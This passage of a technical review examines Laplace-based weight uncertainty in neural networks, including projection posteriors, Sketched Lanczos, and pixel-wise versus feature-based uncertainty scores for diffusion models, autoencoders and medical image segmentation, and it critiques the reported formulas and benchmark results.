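The last two rows add up to the first, apart from rounding. The variance in the gap comes almost entirely from the kernel direction, so a diffusion without kernel steps gives less uncertainty in the gap than at the data. This may be why the diffusion was hardly better than the trained network at detecting unfamiliar images. On a toy sine curve, Roy and colleagues alternated kernel and non-kernel steps. This restores the missing variance but also requires following the curved kernel.

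The projection posterior has the opposite weakness because it treats the data as noise-free. The first example, with one weight and two observations, has no kernel direction. The projection posterior therefore gives zero variance everywhere, even at x = 10, where the exact posterior gives 16.7. Miani and colleagues intend the method for data with little noise, such as images, and leave its use on noisy data as an open problem.

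They also prove that linearized Laplace has positive variance on the training data under reasonable assumptions, and argue that it therefore underfits. This does not follow from their own definition, by which a posterior underfits if its average prediction on the training data differs from the trained network's, because the average prediction of linearized Laplace is exactly the trained network's. Positive variance at the training inputs is correct whenever the targets contain noise.

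The two covariances can also differ by at most 1/(τ + α) in any direction, where τ is the smallest nonzero curvature. In the gap example, τ is 10 and the bound is 0.09. In a large network, though, many curvatures are close to zero, so the bound approaches 1/α, the variance along the kernel directions, and no longer guarantees that the two posteriors are similar.

### Alternating projections

Calculating P_G directly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training output, which means 360 billion entries for an MNIST classifier. Miani and colleagues avoid this inversion by splitting the data into small batches. A change of weights lies in the kernel of the whole dataset exactly when it lies in the kernel of every batch, so the program can process the batches one at a time.

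For a batch with Jacobian J_b, removing the part of a vector v that would change the batch's outputs gives

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v-J_b^\top\,(J_bJ_b^\top)^{-1}J_b\,v$$

With 16 images per batch and ten classes, the matrix to invert has 160 rows. The program can store these small inverses and compute the products with J_b and J_b^⊤ by automatic differentiation. Correcting v for one batch may undo the correction for an earlier one, so the program repeats the cycle through the batches. John von Neumann proved in 1949 that such alternating projections converge to the intersection.

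They converge more slowly when the angles between the subspaces are small. For two lines in a plane that cross at 60 degrees, each cycle multiplies the distance from the crossing by cos² 60°, or 0.25. If the lines cross at 10 degrees, the factor is 0.97, and reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value takes about 150 cycles. Batches of similar images can produce such small angles.

The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, provided that there are many more weights than training outputs. Miani and colleagues estimate that drawing one sample takes as long as training for one epoch per cycle. They used 1,000 iterations and 30 samples for their small image classifiers. If an iteration is a full cycle, as in their estimate, drawing all 30 samples takes as long as 30,000 epochs of training. Training an ensemble would take far less computation.

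Like Roy and colleagues' MNIST classifier, the small classifiers may have fewer weights than training outputs and therefore almost no exact kernel. Running the projections to convergence would then remove nearly all the variance. Any useful variance would lie in directions that the projections shrink slowly. It would remain only because the projections stopped early, so it would depend on the number of cycles as well as α.

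### Setting α for a projected posterior

An advantage of the projection posterior is that maximizing its approximate marginal likelihood gives α in a single formula. The derivation in Miani and colleagues leads to

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}$$

where k is the number of directions with curvature. This agrees with MacKay's formula when all the nonzero curvatures are much larger than α. The paper, however, states the result upside down, as ‖θ*‖²/k. For a squared weight length of 400 and k = 10,000, the correct value is 25 and the published formula gives 0.04, which would make the variances 625 times too large. An error of this kind does not affect the ranking of inputs by variance under the projection posterior, so it leaves those AUROC values unchanged, but it matters for calibration.

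Even with the correct formula, α depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the optimizer found, because ‖θ*‖² differs between them. With one well-determined direction, the weights (1, 1) give α = 0.5, while the equivalent weights (5, 0.2) give α = 0.04.

A scale-invariant Laplace approximation for ReLU networks (2026) addresses this dependence by rescaling the weights before fitting the Gaussian. Unlike the projection, it doesn't remove kernel directions, so it complements the other repairs.

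### Results for the projection posterior

On the test images of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the projection posterior had the same accuracy as the trained network to three decimal places. This is close to what the theory guarantees for the training images. Miani and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, detecting unfamiliar images. They scored each image by the largest variance among the ten class outputs, or by the network's confidence in the case of the trained network. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

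| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Trained network | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Projection posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 92.4 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 71.4 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 87.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 96.0 |

The improvement over the trained network is large only for FashionMNIST, where it also appears with two other sets of unfamiliar images. The comparison with the other Laplace methods is less informative because the spread between runs on MNIST was about 22 percentage points for both.

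### Sketched Lanczos

Someone who only wants to flag unfamiliar inputs does not need samples. The total output variance under the projection posterior has the formula

$$\frac1\alpha\Bigl(\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\lVert J(x)\,U\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions with curvature, and the squared length of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The first term measures how strongly the output responds to all weight changes, and the second subtracts the part in directions that the training data determine.

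Storing U takes a lot of memory because each column has an entry for every weight. In 2024, Marco Miani, Lorenzo Beretta and Søren Hauberg introduced Sketched Lanczos, which compresses the columns. The program produces one Lanczos vector at a time, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix that makes it much shorter, and discards the original. This compression approximately preserves lengths and angles. Rounding errors stop the Lanczos vectors from being perpendicular to each other, so the program corrects this at the end, using only the compressed vectors. It then compresses J(x) the same way to estimate the second term.

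Approximation errors matter most when the two terms are nearly equal, as they should be for familiar inputs. If ‖J(x)‖² is 100 and the true difference is 1, a 1% error in the second term is about as large as the score.

Miani and colleagues included this score in a test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They removed all images of people who were bald or had eyeglasses or mustaches, then trained a network of 3.9 million weights on the rest. They tested how well each method identified the missing groups, and photographs of food, as unfamiliar. Each method could store at most 300 numbers per weight. Sketched Lanczos used 1,000 directions by compressing each to a million numbers, while the other low-rank methods were limited to 300 uncompressed directions. The values are AUROCs in percent.

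| Score | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output of the trained network | 96 | 32 | 57 | 40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96 | 71 | 74 | 61 |
| Linearized Laplace, diagonal | 80 | 54 | 57 | 45 |
| Linearized Laplace, low-rank | 95 | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 95 | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| Projection posterior | 96 | 81 | 75 | 66 |

These are some of the strongest results for weight uncertainty in this line of work. Food is easy to recognize as unfamiliar without weight uncertainty, but the trained network's own output was worse than chance at distinguishing bald people and mustaches from familiar inputs. The low-rank methods also outperformed an ensemble that required training ten networks.

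The gaps between the projection and low-rank linearized Laplace are one or two points, so the results do not clearly favor the projection. Similar scores are unsurprising if the leading curvatures are much larger than α, because linearized Laplace then gives those directions almost no variance, and both methods give the remaining directions the prior variance. The diagonal version scores much lower, which suggests that keeping the correlations between weights matters more than the choice between these two methods. Using three times as many directions did not help Sketched Lanczos here either, so its main benefit is storing more directions in the same memory.

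### From outputs to losses, and to images

Alternating projections require too much computation when each input has many outputs. For autoencoders, the kernel can also disappear. An MNIST autoencoder outputs 47 million pixels across the training set, and a network with 100,000 weights may have very few ways to change its weights that leave all of those pixels unchanged.

Miani and colleagues therefore proposed a *loss-projected* posterior, which preserves the loss on each training example instead of every output. To first order, a step s must satisfy

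$$(\nabla_\theta\,\ell_n)^\top s=0\quad\text{for every training example } n$$

where ℓ_n is the loss on example n. This is one condition per image instead of 784, so the 60,000 MNIST images leave at least 40,000 free dimensions in a network of 100,000 weights.

The weaker condition allows much larger changes to the outputs. Suppose a reconstruction has two pixels, one with an error of 0.1 and one that is exactly right. Moving the second pixel does not change the squared error to first order, so the condition allows it. But moving it by 0.5 raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.26. Linearizing the network does not prevent this, because the squared error is quadratic in the outputs.

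The loss-projected posterior also made classifiers worse. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5% and raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.42 to 2.64, worse than the 2.30 from assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes. But it raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST to 91.4%, the best result in that test.

Miani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that preserving the loss improves calibration. They argue that it keeps the probability of the true class fixed on each training image but lets the probabilities of the other classes vary, which should reduce confidence in wrong answers. Their calibration errors on the small datasets do not support this, because they exceed the same upper limit as those in the earlier benchmark. On MNIST, the trained network's average confidence is 98.1% and its accuracy is 97.7%, so its ECE is at most 0.042, but they report 0.787.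 The ECE must also be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.136 for the loss-projected posterior on MNIST, so that posterior was less well calibrated than the trained network.

The results on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, are more believable, but they mainly show that the method can run on a network of 28 million weights. With a pretrained network of that size, 15 iterations and five samples, the calibration error fell from 0.136 to 0.107. Accuracy also fell, from 72.6% to 71.6%, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scenes barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.6%.

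Roy and colleagues tested the diffusion only on regression and classification. Miani and colleagues also tested the loss-projected posterior on a generative model. They trained variational autoencoders with about 100,000 weights on MNIST and FashionMNIST, kept the encoder fixed, and sampled 20 decoders using five iterations of alternating projections. The decoders produced varied images from the same codes, with high variance along edges and contours. Miani and colleagues describe these as key semantic features, but they report only pictures for the generative model, not scores.

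## Uncertainty about pixels and uncertainty about content, 2023 to 2026

Good weight samples would remove one obstacle to measuring uncertainty about an image's content. The other obstacle is that researchers measure the spread of the outputs pixel by pixel, and a change in a pixel's brightness may or may not change what the image depicts. This would remain a problem even with samples from the exact posterior.

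### A shifted digit and a closed gap

Suppose half of the sampled networks draw a 4 and the other half draw the same 4 one pixel further to the right. The 4 has an open top and is drawn in white pixels (1) on black (0), with strokes two pixels thick. Its left stroke is 10 pixels tall and its right stroke is 20, with a six-pixel gap between them and a crossbar that joins them. When the digit shifts, each horizontal stretch of white loses a pixel on its left and gains one on its right. The digit has 28 such stretches, so 56 pixels change. Each of these pixels is white in half of the draws, so its variance is 0.25, and the 56 variances sum to 14.

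Suppose that half of the networks add a stroke across the top, which turns the 4 into a 9. The stroke covers 12 pixels, so the total variance is only 3, while the harmless shift has almost five times as much.

The order reverses when uncertainty is measured as the variance of a single feature, the average brightness of the 12 pixels in the gap (last column below).

| What varies between draws | Total pixel variance | Variance of the gap's brightness |
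|---|---|---|
| The digit moves by one pixel | 14 | 0.007 |
| A stroke closes the gap | 3 | 0.25 |
| Each gap pixel switches independently | 3 | 0.02 |

The last two rows have identical variance images, but the feature's uncertainty differs between them because it depends on whether the pixels change together. If C is the covariance matrix of the pixels and D holds the derivatives of some features with respect to the pixels, the covariance of the features is, to first order, DCD^⊤. A variance image contains only the diagonal of C, which leaves out the covariances between pixels.

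### Pixel variance in diffusion models

Much of the later evidence comes from diffusion models, which are unrelated to the diffusion over weights that Roy and colleagues proposed. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise added to an image. Generating a new image means starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise in small steps, often 50.

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to such a network, which gives every pixel of the predicted noise ε_t a variance. They then carried these variances through the steps. If a step computes x_{t−1} = a·x_t − b·ε_t plus fresh noise of variance β, the variance of each pixel follows

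$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{t-1}) = a^2\operatorname{Var}(x_t) - 2ab\operatorname{Cov}(x_t,\varepsilon_t) + b^2\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t) + \beta$$

Estimating the covariance takes ten extra runs of the network. Estimating it at only some steps kept total time below twice that of ordinary generation. Summing the final variances gives one score per image.

To test the score, Kou and colleagues generated 60,000 images and discarded the 10,000 most uncertain. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images through the features of a pretrained classifier; lower is better. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the remaining images had an FID of 6.81, compared with 7.24 for a random selection. At 512 × 512, the values were 16.87 and 17.72. These gains are small, and the most uncertain images mostly had cluttered backgrounds.

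In the variance images, the eyes, noses and mouths of faces stood out, as did the outlines of other objects. Kou and colleagues conclude that their estimates "carry semantic information". But brightness also changes sharply between neighboring pixels at these features, so small shifts in position would produce the same pattern.

Measuring uncertainty pixel by pixel may not be BayesDiff's only weakness. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that its recursion mixes weight uncertainty with the sampler's noise, and that using only the last layer leaves out too much. They track only the variance from the weights, using a random subset of weights from all layers. On synthetic sine waves, they kept the least uncertain half of the generated series and trained a second network to distinguish them from real ones. Its AUROC was 62% with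 BayesDiff, 58% with their own recursion restricted to the last layer, and 50%, equivalent to guessing, with the random subset. They tested only time series and points in a plane, so the relevance to images is indirect.

### Comparing images by their features

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, kept the last-layer Laplace approximation but changed what they measured. For each starting noise z, their method works as follows:

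1. Generate an image from z with the trained weights.
2. Draw five sets of last-layer weights from the Gaussian, and generate another image from the same z with each.
3. Pass all six images through CLIP, a network pretrained to match photographs with captions, which turns each image into a list of features.
4. Compute the variance v_j of each feature j over the six images and combine the variances into one score:

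$$u(z) = \tfrac12\sum_j \log\bigl(v_j+\sigma^2\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

This is the entropy of a Gaussian with independent features. The user receives the first image, and the others serve only to compute the score. All six must start from the same noise, because different starting noise would give different images even if the weights were known exactly.

Jazbec and colleagues call the Gaussian over features a *semantic likelihood*. The constant σ² keeps the logarithm finite when a feature doesn't vary, but it also affects the ranking. With σ² = 0.001, a variance of 0.1 in a single feature raises the score by 2.3, while the same total spread evenly over 100 features raises it by 35. The score therefore responds most to small differences across many features. The main text sets σ to 0.001, but the appendix sets σ² to 0.001, which makes the variance a thousand times larger.

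Only the last layer's weights vary, which are 14,000 of 421 million in one of the two main models and 18,000 of 500 million in the other. Unlike a classifier's outputs, the finished image is not linear in these weights, because the output of each step goes back into the whole network at the next one. Small changes in the weights can therefore produce visibly different images.

### Filtering generated images

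For their main test, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images with each model and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. *Precision* is the percentage of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space of a pretrained classifier. *Recall* is the percentage of real images that lie close to generated ones, so it measures diversity.

| Images selected by | FID, ADM model | FID, UViT model | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT |
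|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Sensitivity to added noise, by pixel | 11.39 | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Rarity score | 10.09 | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 |

The feature-based score did clearly better than both pixel-based ones. It was also competitive with realism and rarity, the scores in the last two rows, which use no weight uncertainty and measure how far an image lies from 50,000 real ones. Realism and rarity gave much higher precision but reduced diversity more. Ranking images by generative uncertainty and realism together lowered the UViT model's FID to 7.60, compared with 8.26 for realism and rarity together, so the uncertainty adds information that the distances lack.

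FID also compares images in the feature space of a pretrained network, so it suits a method that measures the same broad kind of difference, even with a different encoder. Filtering also changed the mix of subjects, because some ImageNet classes have higher average uncertainty than others. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the lower recall to this.

The default settings require 250 runs of the denoising network per image beyond the 50 that produce it, so generation takes about six times as much computation. Generating one extra image in 25 steps reduces the extra runs to 25, and the ADM model's FID was still 10.36.

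The comparison with BayesDiff doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because BayesDiff also propagates variances instead of generating several complete images. Jazbec and colleagues ran a cleaner test by computing their own score from pixel values. They call the pixel-based estimates "non-informative", since two images can look nearly identical and still differ greatly in their pixels. Images with cluttered backgrounds again received the highest scores, and those with plain backgrounds the lowest. This supports their argument, but they show only the pictures. An FID for the same 12,000 images would have shown how much of the improvement from 9.46 to 7.89 came from the features.

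### Pixel maps that do follow content

Pixel variance is less of a problem when each output already describes content, as in image segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a class such as tumor or healthy tissue. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023) applied post-hoc Laplace to this task in *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They extended the approximate diagonal that Miani and colleagues had developed for autoencoders to networks with skip connections, which carry values past intermediate layers.

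Experiments tested whether the uncertainty could flag unfamiliar medical images. For prostate scans and skin lesions, Laplace combined with either pixel variance or a pairwise comparison of the sampled predictions gave the highest AUROCs. Dropout did better on brain tumors. However, measures meant to capture noise in the data detected unfamiliar images about as well as those meant to capture weight uncertainty. Good detection therefore doesn't show that the Gaussian over weights supplied the useful information.

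Jazbec and colleagues say there is no principled way to evaluate pixel-wise uncertainty in generated images. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) provides one for artificial CT scans of the aorta. Its network also outlines the channel blood flows through, and a pixel counts as wrong if this outline differs from an expert's at that pixel. The table shows how well pixel variance separates wrong pixels from correct ones, and how it correlates with the share of wrong pixels in small regions.

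| Source of the variance | AUROC, pixels | Correlation, regions | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and starting noise | 83% | 0.65 | 44 |
| Starting noise only | 81% | 0.60 | 42 |
| Four networks and starting noise | 69% | 0.44 | 44 |
| BayesDiff | 49% | −0.24 | 0.22 |

So pixel variance can follow content, but the Laplace version's did not. Its AUROC was at chance, and the regions it marked as most uncertain tended to contain fewer errors. The study suggests that one layer is not enough to represent the whole network's uncertainty. That can't be the full explanation, because changing only the starting noise worked almost as well as the best method and involves no weight uncertainty.

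The study also counts small displacements as errors. If the network draws the vessel wall one pixel too far to the left, the pixels in between count as wrong. This is reasonable for a surgeon's measurements, but it removes the conflict that the shifted digit illustrates, so these results don't show that pixel variance would identify the stroke that separates a 4 from a 9.

### Skin images and a variational autoencoder

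The later work closest to the original autoencoders is *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content* (2025). In it, López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of skin conditions, then computed a linearized variance with the Sketched Lanczos method.

A color image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 output values, far too many to handle separately. López-Pérez and colleagues therefore estimated the total variance from random combinations of pixels. Let P be the projection that removes the leading directions of the GGN, and let r be a vector with one independent standard Gaussian number per output. Then

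$$\mathbb{E}_r\,\lVert P\,J(x)^\top r\rVert^2 = \operatorname{trace}\bigl(J(x)\,P\,J(x)^\top\bigr)$$

The right side is the sum of the output variances, apart from the factor 1/α. Each r requires one backward pass through the network, and averaging over 500 of them replaces 49,152 separate calculations.

The score rose with the reconstruction error and was higher for darker skin, even when every training image showed dark skin. The variances predicted by the encoder did not reflect this difference. However, the reconstruction error is a simpler warning of poor performance than the score, and anyone with the input image can compute it directly.

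In four examples from another dataset, the pixel maps highlighted rulers, ink marks and adhesive patches, which are not part of the skin. The error map missed these objects because the autoencoder reproduced them well. This is some evidence that a better approximation to the posterior improves even pixel-wise uncertainty. But four selected images can't establish how often it works, and the maps may be responding only to the strong edges and unusual colors of objects such as rulers and ink. Comparing the maps with a simple edge detector would help to separate these explanations.

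López-Pérez and colleagues used features from a pretrained network, but only in the training loss, to make the reconstructions sharper. They still computed uncertainty as a sum of pixel variances.

### What a borrowed encoder leaves out

If the encoder gives two images the same features, switching between them adds nothing to the variance that the feature-based score measures, however different the images look to a person. With an encoder that recorded only a digit's horizontal position, the score would show high uncertainty for the shifted 4 and almost none for the choice between a 4 and a 9.

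CLIP has gaps of this kind. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a method that generates images to match the CLIP features of real photographs. Human evaluators could usually recognize the main objects in the generated images, so the features hold much of the content. But one generated wolf had a badly distorted body although its features closely matched those of the original. The paper describes this as a hint that CLIP "pays little attention to an object's anatomical topology". If so, a generator could receive a low uncertainty score even if it produced wolves with differently connected legs from the same starting noise. One wolf is weak evidence, but a filter for generated images should catch wrongly connected limbs.

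Unfamiliar images are also a risk, because the encoder's weights are fixed and the score doesn't include the encoder's uncertainty. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that using CLIP limits their method to natural images. In the CT study, a detector based on feature distances had an AUROC of 43% to 44% for scans with metal stents, which were absent from the training data, while most of the pixel-based methods reached 75% to 85%. This detector differs from the semantic likelihood, but its failure shows that feature distances can perform worse than chance on an important object.

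An encoder trained for the domain has the same limitation. *L-FUSION* (Müller et al., 2025) puts a Laplace approximation on a segmentation layer that follows a pretrained ultrasound encoder. That layer's uncertainty depends on the scan only through the encoder's features, so it cannot reflect anything the encoder discards.

### A ranking without a scale

Jazbec and colleagues tested whether their score ranks bad images above good ones, a test that doesn't require the score to be calibrated. They fixed α and the noise variance at 1 without tuning, and some scores are several hundred below zero. A user can't tell from such a score how likely an image is to be defective. Calibration is also hard to define for generated images, because no correct image exists to compare them with.

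It is even unclear how much the ranking depends on the Laplace approximation. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models*, Seij, Naesseth and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to networks that generate molecules, measuring the variance of the noise predictions instead of using features. The correlation between uncertainty and the stability of the molecules was −0.284 with the fitted Gaussian, and −0.269 when they discarded the curvature and gave every uncertain weight the same variance. The version without curvature was slightly better for chemical validity.

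Seij and colleagues conclude that the score behaves more like a measure of sensitivity to small weight changes than like Bayesian uncertainty. It still helped with small molecules, where generating 20,000 and keeping the 10,000 least uncertain raised the share of stable ones by about 10%. The same filter did not meaningfully help with larger, drug-like molecules, and they suggest trying features from a molecular encoder next. Nobody has reported the corresponding test for images, which would keep the semantic likelihood unchanged and replace the fitted Gaussian with equal noise on every weight.

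### The test that autoencoders still lack

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have applied a feature-space measure to the autoencoders of Miani and colleagues. It would take little computation to pass each sampled reconstruction through a network trained on handwritten digits and measure the spread of the resulting features. CLIP would be a poor choice for small gray digits, but a digit classifier's features would change more when a loop closes than when the digit shifts.

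An autoencoder also allows a calibration test that a generator does not, because the original image is available. With features h, one could bin the images by the predicted variance of h and compare it with the squared distance between the features of the average reconstruction and those of the original:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta\bigl[h(f_\theta(x))\bigr] \quad\text{against}\quad \bigl\lVert h(\bar f(x)) - h(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

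As with pixels, part of the distance would come from detail that the two-number code can't hold.

The weight samples would have to improve first, because the post-hoc reconstructions varied so much that many pixel values must have been outside the valid range. A digit classifier is not trained on such images, so the spread of its features would mostly reflect how it responds to corrupted inputs. Linearized samples or a narrower Gaussian would produce images that look more like digits.

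Even a successful test would produce only one number per image. A reader could use it to identify an ambiguous 4, but not to tell which stroke is in doubt. Jazbec and colleagues return to pixel variance when they want a map of the uncertainty.
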